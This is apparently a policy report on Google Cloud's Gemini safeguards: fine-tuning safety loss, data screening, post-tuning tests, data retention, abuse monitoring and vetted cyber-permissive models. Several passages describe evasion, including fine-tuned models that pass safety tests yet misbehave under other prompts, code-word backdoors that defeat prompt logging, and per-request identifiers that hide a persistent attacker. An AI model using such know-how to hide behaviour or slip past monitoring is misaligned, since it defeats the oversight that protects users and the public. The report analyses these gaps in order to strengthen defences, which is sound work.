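**Screening the data.** An operator can also check the training file for harmful examples and remove them or reject the job. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers mixed 1,500 harmful questions and answers into ordinary training data. The best screening method they tried, which used GPT-4o, missed 392 of the questions. Those raised the rate of harmful answers in three open models to between 20% and 50%, compared with more than 50% without screening.

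Better classifiers would catch more harmful data, but even a perfect harm filter would not prevent the accidental damage from Alpaca and Dolly, because those datasets are harmless. *DataShield* looks instead for examples that are likely to weaken safety, whether or not they are harmful in themselves.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the damage before any training. They compiled more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model noticeably worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or sycophantic. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher risk to a case that went wrong than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. The researchers then built a system that scored 0.80, in which one model reads the dataset and a simple formula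 combines its ratings with past results.

Chen and colleagues' system also helped find damaging examples that OpenAI's filter for training data had missed. When the researchers removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment but improved little in open-ended conversations. An operator could use such forecasts to decide which jobs to examine more closely, but they are not yet accurate enough to be the basis for approving or rejecting one.

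Two further studies from late 2026 show why an operator shouldn't rely only on screening training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues) found that adding clean data to a harmful dataset can make the result worse.

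**Testing the tuned model.** Testing a model after fine-tuning can catch damage whatever its cause, including damage from harmless data. Operators can automate much of this testing. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers gave AI agents the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and asked them to rate the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the agents on 13 models they had tuned through OpenAI's service, eight with known attacks and five with harmless data.

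If a test shows damage, the operator may be able to repair the model without retraining it. Seth and colleagues restored part of the clinical assistant's safety by adjusting its weights layer by layer, which took about four seconds. Its refusal rate on the standard test rose from 57.5% to 72%, still below the original 87%, and its medical knowledge did not decline. A cruder repair at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5%, so the operator would also have to test the repaired model.

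The main weakness of testing is that a model can behave well on the test and badly elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When the researchers added a system instruction about coding, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code training data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. This happened although no one had tried to hide anything from the test. Qi and colleagues showed that someone who wants to hide the damage can make a model pass a standard safety check.

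A tuned model is less likely to pass an operator's tests by accident if they include prompts that resemble the customer's own data. For the lender's credit model, that would mean asking about loans and protected characteristics as well as weapons. Google is well placed to run such tests because it already holds the data and the tuned model. A customer testing alone should use the system instructions that its application will use, repeat each test several times, and ask some ordinary open-ended questions to catch changes in behaviour that a count of refusals would miss.

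## Reserved capacity and data isolation

An insurer that fine-tunes Gemini gets an adapter that no other customer can use, but the base model is the same one Google serves to everyone else. The training file, the encryption keys and any reserved capacity belong to the insurer's own project, which is Google Cloud's unit for grouping a customer's resources. As far as Google's documents show, customers share both the computers that run the model and the classifiers that filter its answers.

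The isolation promises in Google's contract mainly protect customers' privacy, but one of them may also restrict how Google can test a tuned model for safety.

### What Provisioned Throughput reserves

Google Cloud sells Provisioned Throughput as a fixed-price subscription that reserves capacity for one model in one location. Without it, customers pay for what they use and may get errors when demand is high. A subscription lasts a week, a month, three months or a year, and according to Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput*, customers can't cancel partway through.

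When a request arrives, Google doesn't know how long the answer will be, so it makes an estimate. If the estimate fits within the customer's remaining quota, the request counts against the reservation. Otherwise it goes through as pay-as-you-go. Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput* explains that Google corrects the quota once the answer is complete. A customer can mark a request "dedicated" to use only the reserved quota, or "shared" to use only pay-as-you-go. Google Cloud's sample code sets this option on the connection and uses the ordinary model name.

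Google's descriptions differ on whether customers get their own hardware. Broyde, a Google Cloud engineer, describes reserved capacity in *Quantitatively Right-Sizing Gemini Provisioned Throughput for Your Workloads* as "dedicated capacity" that avoids the competition of a shared pool. The phrase suggests separate machines, but in its July 2026 service terms Google Cloud promises only "commercially reasonable efforts to prioritize" the customer's traffic. Since May 2026 it has also had a service level agreement on how fast reserved Gemini models generate text.

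Provisioned Throughput most likely gives customers priority on a shared service, without a separate copy of the model. Priority would mean little to a customer with its own machines, because no other customers would be waiting to use them. The quota also suggests a shared service, since one request can fall within it and another, a second later, can exceed it. Google may set machines aside internally, but the terms give customers no right to them. By contrast, Google Cloud describes Sole-Tenant Nodes, a product for ordinary computing, as dedicated hardware.

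Single Zone Provisioned Throughput is a variant for customers whose processing must stay in a particular region. It uses the same units and prices, and Google Cloud presents it as a choice of location without mentioning exclusive machines.

None of these documents sets different filters or monitoring for reserved traffic. The contract section on Provisioned Throughput covers only priority and Google's right to discontinue it, normally with six months' notice. Google's release notes list Provisioned Throughput as one way to buy Gemini 4 Neon and place the model under the contract section for Google Frontier Models, with no exemption for reserved traffic. Whether Google logs prompts to detect abuse depends on the customer's contract and the model, and probably not on how the customer pays. Reserving capacity also doesn't make a deployment private in the sense that the Framework treats as less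 risky, because a chatbot on reserved capacity can still be open to the public.

### Working out how much to buy

Google sells the capacity in generative AI scale units, each of which provides 685 tokens per second for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Different types of token use up this capacity at different rates, which Google calls burndown rates. The release notes don't give Hydrogen's burndown rates, so this example uses those for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements*. An input token counts as 1 token, an input token that Google has cached from an earlier request as 0.1, and an output token as 5.

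Suppose a bank's help assistant receives two questions per second. Each request has 6,000 input tokens, mostly instructions and product terms, and each answer has 300 tokens:

6,000 × 1 + 300 × 5 = 7,500 weighted tokens per question

7,500 × 2 = 15,000 weighted tokens per second

15,000 ÷ 685 = 21.9

The bank needs 22 units. If 5,000 of the input tokens are the same every time and always come from the cache, each question counts as 3,000 weighted tokens (1,000 + 500 + 1,500), and the bank needs only 9 units.

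Reasoning tokens can raise the figure again. In January 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported models* counted them at the same rate as answer tokens for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. If Hydrogen works the same way, 500 reasoning tokens per question would raise the bank's total from nine units to 17.

Provisioned Throughput has been generally available for supervised fine-tuned models since 4 November 2026. A tuned model and its base model share the same quota, but tuned requests can use it up faster, in proportion to their higher price. If the tuned model's price is 1.5 times the base price, work that needs 10 units on the base model would need about 15 on the tuned one.

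Google reviews orders before activating them. The console shows customers whether an order is pending review, approved or active and, since November, whether Google has declined it. The release notes don't give the criteria for approval, but an order specifies a model, location, amount and term, so the review is probably about available capacity. It would be a poor safety check on tuned models because, according to Google Cloud, capacity bought for a base model also serves tuned versions created in the same project. A customer could presumably train a new version after approval and run it on that capacity.

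### What Google promises about customer data

Google's main promises on data and tuned models are in sections 15 to 20 of the July terms. Google has since changed the terms. Its November release notes cite sections 31 and 34 for frontier models, but in the July version those sections cover other products. The promises may have changed too.

Under section 18, Google won't use customer data to train or fine-tune any AI model without the customer's permission or instruction. Customer data includes prompts and the model's answers, but not project names or resource labels. A tuning job counts as an instruction, so Google may train the insurer's adapter on the insurer's letters but may not use them to train the next Gemini model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* extends this commitment to preview models.

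Read literally, "any AI/ML models" includes the classifiers Google uses as safety filters. Google would then need permission to train a filter on prompts from a customer who had tried to misuse Gemini, though other terms the customer has accepted could give that permission. Section 18 covers only training, so it doesn't prevent Google from reading a prompt or using it to find a software fault. Other parts of the contract govern those uses.

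Preview features also have weaker protection. Unless its documentation makes an exception, Google's data processing addendum and general commitment on data location don't apply to them, and Google tells customers not to use them for personal data. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is still in preview, so an insurer would need to find such an exception before using it on real claims letters, which contain names and medical details.

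Section 20(h) limits what Google can store outside the customer's account without the customer's permission or instruction. Google can keep a prompt there only for as long as is "reasonably necessary" to produce the answer, and it can't keep the answer there at all. The limit doesn't apply to storage inside the account, and several platform features have their own exceptions.

Section 16 covers data location. For the services on Google's list, a customer can choose a multi-region, such as the United States or the European Union, and Google will store and process the customer's data only there. Narrower choices are available for some models. For example, customers have been able to keep Gemini 3.8 Flash processing in Canada or Japan since 9 November.

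A customer loses this control if it uses Google's global endpoint, where any region may handle a request. An insurer that copies its tuned model there gets wider availability but can no longer tell its regulator where the processing happens. Reserved capacity may have the same problem. In January 2026, Google Cloud's guide to supported models stated that traffic above the reserved quota goes to the global endpoint by default. This appears in a passage about global orders, so it may not apply to regional ones, but a customer with strict location rules should check before relying on a reservation. Marking requests "dedicated" would prevent the overflow.

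Customers with stricter requirements can use Assured Workloads, a Google Cloud service for regulated work. It can keep processing within one country or the EU and prevent Google staff outside the chosen region from accessing the data.

Google encrypts stored data with its own keys by default. Customers can instead use keys they manage themselves, and since 19 October they have been able to do this for tuning jobs and tuned models in the Gemini 3 series. If the insurer disabled its key, the stored adapter should become unreadable, even to Google. But Google has to decrypt the adapter to answer the insurer's requests, so the key doesn't hide the model from Google while it is in use.

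The platform also supports Access Transparency, which gives customers a log of when Google staff access their content. Google Cloud warns that some of its generative AI features don't support every security control, so customers have to check each feature they use.

### Caching, grounding and zero data retention

Zero data retention, a setup in which Google keeps no prompts or outputs after answering, is not the default because several features store data. A customer has to deal with each feature separately.

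As a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to relate the tokens to one another. Google can cache these numbers and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. It keeps inputs, outputs and derived data in memory for up to 24 hours. When memory is full, some models also use durable caching, which writes the keys and values to encrypted storage for up to 24 hours. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon use durable caching by default when requests share at least their first 4,096 tokens.

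Google never uses one project's cache to serve another project, and it doesn't train models on cached data. But customers can't encrypt the durable cache with their own keys. An insurer that encrypts its tuned model and training data with its own key could still have data derived from its prompts stored under Google's key.

It's unclear how durable caching fits with section 20(h), since Google keeps this data in its serving system after the answer is finished. Google may consider the keys and values different from the prompt, or it may treat leaving caching on as permission.

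Grounding lets the model look up current information before answering. When a customer uses Grounding with Google Search, Google stores the search queries it derives from prompts, and any context the customer supplied, for up to three days without linking them to the customer or its users. For Grounding with Google Maps, Google stores the prompts, context and answers for 30 days, and the contract makes no similar commitment to keep them separate from the customer's identity. Customers can't turn off storage for either service. The contract describes the storage as "reasonably necessary" and treats the customer as having instructed Google to use the stored data for debugging.

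The table lists the main steps to zero data retention, apart from those that concern logging for abuse.

| Feature | What Google stores | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In-memory caching | Inputs, outputs and derived data, up to 24 hours | Turn off all caching for the project |
| Durable caching | Keys and values, up to 24 hours | Turn off durable caching, or all caching |
| Grounding with Google Search | Queries and context, up to three days | Use Web Grounding for Enterprise instead |
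| Grounding with Google Maps | Prompts, context and answers, 30 days | Avoid the feature |
| Interactions API, for conversations of several turns | Prompts, answers and the state of the conversation | Set "store" to false in every request |
| Resuming a live voice or video session | Prompts and answers, up to 24 hours | Leave it off, as it is by default |
| Request-response logging | Some requests and answers, in a database table that the customer designates | Leave it off, as it is by default |
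| Deep Research agent | Prompts and session data, seven days | Avoid the agent, or delete each session early |

The Interactions API stores data unless the customer turns storage off, which is easy to miss. Its half-price option for work that can wait requires storage and keeps the state of each interaction for seven days.

Even a customer that takes every step may not reach zero retention. Under its standard contract, Google may log prompts to detect abuse, and for some advanced models it may log both prompts and answers regardless of the customer's settings.

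Zero retention can also be expensive. The bank in the sizing example needed nine units with caching and 22 without it. Turning off only durable caching would preserve much of the saving, but prompts and answers would stay in memory for up to a day.

These steps affect requests to a model but don't delete tuning data. If an insurer turned off all caching and logging, Google could still hold a processed copy of its claims letters and an adapter trained on them. If the letters are the insurer's most sensitive data, deleting old tuning jobs and models may matter more than the caching settings.

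### Whether Google may test a customer's tuned model

Under Section 15(b), neither "Google nor any third party not authorized by Customer may access or use" a customer's Modified Google Models, even after the contract ends. The insurer therefore has exclusive use of its modified models, although Google owns the intellectual property in them.

Google would have to send prompts to a tuned model to test it for safety. That counts as using the model, and section 15(b) has no exception for safety, although Google wrote explicit exceptions elsewhere in the terms, such as for debugging Search and Maps. On a strict reading, Google would therefore need the insurer's consent. The words "not authorized by Customer" may apply only to third parties, but the insurer could presumably still consent by waiving a promise that Google made for its benefit.

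However, the clause can't forbid everything it seems to. Google has to load and run the model to answer the insurer's requests, so the clause must at least allow what the customer has asked for. If Google announced that every tuning job ended with a safety test, a customer who started a job would arguably be asking for the test too. OpenAI's tuning service already seems to include such a test.

Google might also rely on its right to investigate suspected abuse under another part of the contract. But sending a model new prompts goes much further than reading what a customer has already sent it, and section 15(b) doesn't specify which term would prevail.

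The strict reading seems right for a test that Google starts on its own initiative after handing over the model. A published test that is part of the tuning service is much easier to defend, and Google could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to its terms. A customer that wants its model tested can already authorise this.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers tuned Gemini models. They appear to fit the definition of a Modified Google Model, which mentions fine-tuning and distilling. But tuning Gemini produces an adapter, and the terms also define a "Customer Adapter Model", an adapter that a customer creates with its own data, which section 15(b) doesn't mention. The natural reading is that the base model and the adapter together make up a Modified Google Model, but someone who wanted to test the adapter could argue otherwise.

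Without touching customers' models, Google can tune its own copies of Gemini on public datasets, both harmless and harmful, and measure how much safety they lose. It couldn't use the insurer's letters without permission, because that would be training on customer data. These experiments would show how easily tuning weakens Gemini's safety in general, but not whether the insurer's version still refuses to help with a weapon.

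### Security flaws and fixes

Sole access also depends on keeping outsiders away from customers' models. In March 2026, Google Cloud fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker intercept model files during upload. When customers used Google's Python software to upload a model from their own computers without naming a storage location, the software chose a default one. An attacker who had already registered that location's name might have received the files, a trick known as bucket squatting. The software now checks who owns the location and gives default locations random names, but only customers who install the newer version get this protection.

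Google fixed another flaw in July, in web applications that customers had generated with Agent Studio, the platform's tool for designing prompts. An attacker could make the application's server send requests to addresses it should not contact. The corrected code accepts only approved Google Cloud addresses. Google couldn't repair applications that customers had already downloaded, so it told them to regenerate and redeploy any created before 1 July.

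Both flaws were in software around the models. Neither fix suggests that one customer could reach another's Gemini adapter inside Google's serving system, but a list of fixes can't confirm that the adapters are isolated there.

An intruder with the insurer's login credentials could query the tuned model without exploiting a flaw in the serving system, because Google would treat the requests as the insurer's own. In November Google changed CodeMender, its tool for finding and repairing security flaws in code, so that it no longer sends customers' access tokens to addresses outside Google's domain.

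## Abuse monitoring and the logging exception for frontier models

Google's abuse monitoring runs outside the model, so a customer can't weaken it by fine-tuning. Turning off the adjustable content filters shouldn't weaken it either, because Google Cloud's guide to abuse monitoring lists exceptions for certain contracts but not for filter settings. But a customer's contract and choice of model determine how much Google may record. For some companies with tuned models, Google logs no prompts by default.

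### From detection to suspension

The automated classifiers check for breaches of the Acceptable Use Policy, which applies to Google Cloud in general, and the Prohibited Use Policy, which applies to generative AI. If they flag the bank's help assistant because a visitor has got it to write messages for a fraud, Google may log the prompts for its staff to review. If the bank doesn't deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google may suspend or end the bank's access to the Agent Platform or to other Google Cloud services. The bank could then also lose access to any databases it keeps on Google Cloud.

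Section 4.3 of the Google Cloud Terms of Service, which Google Cloud added in October 2024, lets Google log these prompts. It applies despite the limits that section 20(h) of the service terms places on storing prompts. Google may use the logs only to check whether the customer has broken Google's rules.

Under the July 2026 service terms, Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects the customer of using Gemini's answers to create a similar model, or of putting Gemini in an application aimed at people under 18. Neither is among the severe harms in the Framework. The Google Cloud Terms of Service have a separate section on suspension, which presumably covers more dangerous misuse.

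Google publishes little about what the classifiers can detect. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) referred readers to the guide on content filters for technical details, which suggests that the two kinds of classifier were related. Google has since removed this reference. If the abuse classifiers still work like the content filters, they could also struggle with dry technical questions. But Google's policies are broader than the four filter categories, so it may well use additional classifiers to enforce them.

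Google's wording also doesn't commit it to a minimum level of checking. Google "may" log a prompt and employees "may" assess it, and Google Cloud's guide to responsible AI refers to processes that "may be utilized" to help detect abuse. The lack of a minimum would be a serious gap if Google relied on monitoring to justify releasing a model at a CCL.

### The rules for each kind of model

Google Cloud has separate monitoring rules for ordinary Google models, for Google Frontier Models, and for other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI".

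| | Ordinary Google models | Google Frontier Models | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google may log | Prompts, after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Prompts and answers | All prompts and answers |
| Maximum retention | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days in the guide, 60 in the contract |
| Where the logs are | In the customer's chosen region | Inside the customer's environment | Outside the customer's account, in its chosen region |
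| Encryption with the customer's own keys | No | No | No |
| Reading by Google staff | Flagged prompts | Flagged prompts, but only for customers on the online terms | Prompts and answers, where necessary |
| Exemptions | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default | None listed for logging | Some projects, if the model's developer approves |
| Models | Most Gemini models, including those customers can tune | Gemini 4 Neon and the cyber version of Gemini 4 Argon | Some Claude and GPT models, but no Gemini models |

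The rules for ordinary models have become stricter since September 2025, when Google kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days, exempted customers who paid by invoice, and let others request an exemption through an online form. After renaming the platform in April 2026, Google Cloud published rules that raised the limit to 90 days and exempted only customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract they sign separately instead of accepting the standard online terms.

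The form was still available then, but the guide no longer includes it. A company on the online terms that pays by invoice has therefore lost its automatic exemption and has no published way to request another. The guide doesn't cover what happened to exemptions Google had already approved.

Google added section 34 of the contract, which covers Google Frontier Models, in the second half of 2026. It isn't in Google Cloud's list of contract changes up to 29 July, but the release notes cite it on 18 November. According to the monitoring guide, section 34 allows Google to log prompts and answers to ensure safe use and compliance with the customer's agreement. Google can do this without a classifier flagging anything first.

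Google may also process this text automatically to create "anonymized shingles" and analyse patterns of use. The guide doesn't describe the method, but in text analysis a shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words. The more shingles two texts share, the more similar they are. With three-word shingles, "how do I open a new claim" and "how do I open a travel claim" have seven different shingles between them and share three ("how do I", "do I open" and "I open a"), so one common measure of similarity gives 3/7, or about 0.43.

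Google could use this technique to find the same jailbreak in many requests, even if people changed a few words. It would be less useful against someone asking original questions about a pathogen, because those questions might not resemble anything Google had seen before.

Google stores the frontier logs inside the customer's environment. This is probably why it can keep answers as well as prompts, since section 20(h) restricts only what Google stores outside the customer's account. The guide doesn't specify whether the customer can read or delete the logs. If the customer can delete them, the logs would be of little use against a customer who intended to misuse the model.

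Section 34 gives Google's employees no right to read the logs. Google Cloud therefore considers the logging compatible with zero data retention for customers with a Master Agreement, even though it can keep the logs for 30 days. Section 4.3 still applies to customers on the online terms, so employees may read those customers' prompts if the classifiers flag them.

Google Cloud's documents differ on which models belong in this category. The monitoring guide lists only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version for approved security work. But the release notes describe Gemini 4 Neon as a Google Frontier Model under section 34 and refer readers to the monitoring guide for details. The guide is probably out of date, and a bank that uses Neon should assume that Google may log its prompts and answers. The release notes place the cyber version of Neon under a different section, 31.

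Google's release notes don't mention section 34 for the standard versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon or Hydrogen. This is odd for Argon and Carbon, because Google calls each of them "Google's frontier model" in the same notes. The section may apply to them even though the notes omit it, or Google may use "frontier" more loosely in product descriptions than in contracts. Customers would have to ask Google. The monitoring guide doesn't link the category to the Framework either, so a model's inclusion isn't evidence that it has reached a CCL.

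The **Advanced AI** category currently covers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including all versions of Claude Mythos and GPT Astra. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last updated in May 2026, is an extra contract that customers must accept for each project before using these models. By accepting it, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 60 days, and employees may read them when necessary. The addendum overrides the customer's earlier logging choices and has no general exemption for customers with a Master Agreement.

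For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also requires the customer to let Google share the data with Anthropic. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models, which exempts approved projects from the addendum. For partner and open models outside the Advanced AI category, Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default.

Google gives itself more power to investigate misuse of some competitors' models than misuse of Gemini 4 Neon. Those competitors' own requirements may be part of the reason. Google could extend the same rules to a Gemini model, since the guide's heading for ordinary models allows for Google designating one of its own as Advanced AI. The addendum promises 30 days' notice before Google adds a feature that is already generally available.

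### What Google could see

Suppose the insurer runs a public chatbot on a tuned version of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The adjustable filters are off, and the tuning has weakened the model's safety training. A visitor persuades the chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Another visitor tries the same thing with the bank's assistant, which uses the standard version of Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows what the monitoring rules would let Google keep and read in each case.

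| Customer and contract | What Google may keep | What employees may read |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with a Master Agreement | No prompts or answers, by default | Nothing |
| Insurer on the online terms | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Flagged prompts |
| Bank with a Master Agreement | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Nothing |
| Bank on the online terms | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Flagged prompts |

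If the insurer has a Master Agreement, it is unclear whether Google's classifiers still run on ordinary models. The guide first limits the process for these models to customers on the online terms, then explains that customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from prompt logging. The classifiers probably still run, because the explanation is more specific. Without a log of its own, Google may know only that a classifier has raised an alarm. It could ask the insurer to investigate, but would have to rely on the insurer's records.

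If the bank has a Master Agreement, Google can analyse the whole exchange automatically, but section 34 doesn't let an employee check whether the alarm was justified. Google would have to act on the automated result or ask the bank to look into it.

Google may have given Neon closer monitoring because it is a newer model and could give an attacker more help, which would fit the Framework's focus on capability. But a customer may have damaged the tuned model's safety training, and if that customer has a Master Agreement, the tuned model gets the least monitoring of any case in the table.

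One defence of the exemption is that companies with a Master Agreement are usually large and well known to Google. They have legal departments and a lot to lose, so they are less likely than an anonymous account holder to deliberately misuse a model. But the exemption also covers everyone who uses the insurer's chatbot. Google doesn't know the visitor who asks it about poison, or an intruder who has stolen an employee's credentials.

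### Whether the rules cover tuned models

The monitoring guide doesn't mention tuned models, but it probably covers them, because its rules apply to Google's generative AI services in general and customers run their tuned models on those services. Google Cloud's release notes don't describe any of the tunable Gemini 3 models as a Google Frontier Model, so tuned models appear to fall under the ordinary rules.

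Section 15(b) of the service terms, which may stop Google from testing a customer's tuned model without consent, could also hinder an investigation. When a flagged prompt was sent to the original Gemini, the employee reviewing it can send it to the same model and see roughly how it answers. If the prompt was sent to a tuned model, which might answer quite differently, the employee probably couldn't try it on that model.

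A log of prompts alone is therefore less informative for a tuned model. A dishonest customer could make it almost useless by training the model to give harmful answers to harmless-looking code words. The classifiers might catch those answers, but the guide doesn't specify whether they check answers as well as prompts. Logging the answers, as section 34 allows for frontier models, would solve much of this problem.

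The guide also doesn't mention monitoring training files. The dishonest customer's file would contain both the code words and the harmful answers, so it could reveal the customer's intentions much more clearly than the later prompts would.

### The cases for privacy and safety

The insurer has good reasons not to want logging. Its prompts contain claimants' names and medical details, and a law firm's prompts might contain confidential advice. A log is another copy of this material that a hacker might steal or a court might order Google to hand over. The customer can't protect the copy with its own encryption key.

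False alarms would affect some customers much more than others. A forum moderator or a drugs charity does harmless work, but Google's employees would probably read its prompts more often than those of a company writing advertisements. Under the ordinary rules, Google can at least avoid logging most customers' prompts, because it logs them only after a classifier has flagged something.

But logging that starts only after a flag may start too late. If a person asks ten questions about a pathogen and only the last one triggers a classifier, Google may have no record of the first nine. A complete log from the previous 30 days could show how the questions fit together. It could also show how a jailbreak worked, which would help Google fix the weakness, or show that a flagged customer had an innocent reason for asking. A 30-day log would still not cover the early stages of a project that lasted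 for months.

The safety case for logging frontier models is stronger for severe harm, but only if someone can investigate alerts. A classifier may lack the judgement to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, so relying on it alone could lead Google to suspend the researcher or let the attacker keep access.

When a classifier detects a risk of severe harm, Google could allow a few authorised employees to read the relevant part of the log, including logs from customers with a Master Agreement. Its Access Transparency service could show the customer each time an employee did so. This arrangement would intrude less than the Advanced AI rules, which don't limit reading to cases of suspected severe harm. Google could apply it to tuned models too, if it also logged their answers.

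### Safety identifiers

The bank can attach anonymised labels, called safety identifiers, to its visitors' requests. Google Cloud made them generally available on 11 November 2026 for Gemini and for Veo, its video model. The bank might give each visitor a random code. If Google found a violation, it could tell the bank which code was attached to the request without knowing the visitor's name.

The feature is for resellers and for applications that serve many separate customers or users. Monitoring can be particularly difficult with resellers because Google may have no direct contract with the people using the model. In July 2026 Google Cloud also clarified its reseller terms on possible abuse by customers who haven't accepted Google's terms of service.

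In the forum post *Feature request*, a developer says their company was making an application in which people talked to Gemini directly from their phones, so the company couldn't check what they said before it reached Google. One abusive user could put the company's access at risk, and Google had no way to sanction only that person. The developer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already accepted user identifiers. Google's new labels may not help this company, because the release note lists standard Gemini requests and video generation but not the Live API, which handles voice conversations.

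An identifier is most useful if it stays the same for each person. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends hashing an email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse. A hashed email address isn't fully anonymous, though, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one the same way and look for a match. A random code that only the bank can connect to a visitor would protect privacy better.

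Stable identifiers could also help Google connect questions that look harmless individually. This would work best for frontier models, because with those models Google may log requests that no classifier has flagged. The release note describes only attributing violations to individual users, so Google may not use the identifiers this way.

The customer creates the identifiers, and Google doesn't require them. A dishonest customer could leave them out, or put a new one on every request, making one persistent attacker look like hundreds of people. Even an honest bank would have trouble labelling visitors who don't log in, since someone it had blocked could return with a different browser and get a new identifier.

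## Cyber models with fewer restrictions for approved customers

Google can use a safety identifier to tell which requests came from the same person, but not whether that person is honest. For security work, it provides versions of Gemini with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks, but only to customers it has checked and approved in advance through its Fairwind Program. Google Cloud released such versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon in October and November 2026. Cyber attacks are one of the Framework's domains, so here Google itself is loosening a safeguard against severe harm.

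### What the cyber versions allow

Defenders often need the same help as attackers. The bank might employ penetration testers, who attack its systems to find weak points before criminals do. If they suspect a flaw in the payment software, they may need working attack code to find out how serious it is. A criminal could ask for the same code in the same words, so a model can't distinguish the tester from the criminal by the request alone.

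Google DeepMind designed the standard version of Argon to refuse harmful requests while still helping with dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could also be used for harm. The company invites security teams to apply to Fairwind. The same page offers scientists a free increase in their usage allowance for a coding tool but does not mention fewer restrictions, so it has no equivalent of the cyber versions for a vaccine researcher whose prompts Gemini blocks.

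Google Cloud labels these versions "cyber-permissive", but its release notes don't list the requests that they accept and the standard ones refuse. The best indication is the list of permitted dual-use tasks in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*:

- authorised threat simulation, which means rehearsing an attack with the target's consent;
- reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates;
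- malware analysis.

Partners may do this work only for defence or academic research. A press report, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), says the model goes to trusted defenders "without cyber guardrails". That phrase is stronger than "permissive", and Google may still block some cyber requests.

The standard models allow some work that looks like an attack. Any customer can use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with the standard version of Neon. According to Google Cloud, the tool can run proof-of-concept attacks to check whether a suspected flaw is real. The cyber versions probably matter more for work outside CodeMender, such as testing a live network or taking apart malware.

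Google describes the changes only in terms of cyber security, so the protections against biological weapons and child sexual abuse material presumably remain. If Google made the cyber versions only by switching off some classifiers, the model should behave as before on other subjects. But if it trained the model to refuse less, the training might also have weakened refusals on other subjects, as fine-tuning has done in experiments. Google would then need to test the cyber versions for biological risks too.

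### Who can apply and what Google checks

Google launched Fairwind on 2 September 2026 with an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the groups that get access first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. The programme had more than 650 partners at launch. According to Google DeepMind, only some partners get the cyber models, so fewer organisations may have the Gemini 4 versions.

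The bank would apply through its Google Cloud account team. Google would then run a background check on the bank, looking at its security history and its record of ethical conduct. If Google approved the application, the bank would have to accept several conditions:

- Only its internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the model.
- Each person must log in individually, using multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. A hardware security key is a common example, because a fake login page can't capture it as it could a password.
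- The bank must keep track of which employees have access and how they use it.
- It may not share the model, pass it on or sell access to it.

Google checks the organisation and lets the bank choose the individual users. Google could hardly investigate every security analyst at 650 organisations, but this arrangement makes the programme depend on how carefully each partner hires and supervises its staff.

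Smaller defenders may struggle to join the programme. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software has no internal security team and may not be a Google Cloud customer. A consultancy that tests other companies' systems has the right skills, but the rule about internal teams leaves unclear whether the consultancy could use the model on clients' systems. Google plans to expand access, and Flynn points out that customers outside the programme can use CodeMender with the public models.

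### A setting compared with a separate model

A developer can switch to a cyber version about as easily as changing a content filter, by naming a different model in the request. Unlike a filter change, the switch works only after Google has added the customer to an allowlist of approved customers. Supervised fine-tuning is a third way a customer can end up with weaker safeguards.

| | Adjustable content filters | Supervised fine-tuning | Cyber-permissive model |
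|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer | Any customer | Approved organisations |
| What it can loosen | Screening of answers in four harm categories | The model's refusals, possibly on any subject | Restrictions on cyber work |
| Who decides how far | The customer | The customer, through its training data | Google |
| Check on the customer's purpose | None | None documented | Background check and conditions of use |

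The Framework's examples of mitigations against misuse include safety training, monitoring, verifying users and acting against accounts. The cyber versions fit this list fairly well, because Google relies less on refusals and more on knowing who the customer is and being able to cut off its access. When a customer switches off the adjustable filters, Google doesn't add another safeguard to compensate. That is easier to justify for filters that mostly deal with everyday harms.

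Fine-tuning fits the list worst because it can weaken safety training, which is on the list, and Google documents no extra verification to make up for the loss. In November, Google let any customer fine-tune the standard Gemini 3.8 Flash, which weakens the defence that customers can tune only older and less capable models. Google had restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to approved partners in September, when Flynn called it the company's most advanced cyber model.

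Customers would struggle to recreate the cyber model's skills by fine-tuning. Reducing refusals would be easier, though they might still run into filters outside the model. If Google thinks a less restricted cyber version of this model calls for a background check, it should at least test whether customers can get close to it by fine-tuning.

### Whether Google assessed the cyber versions separately

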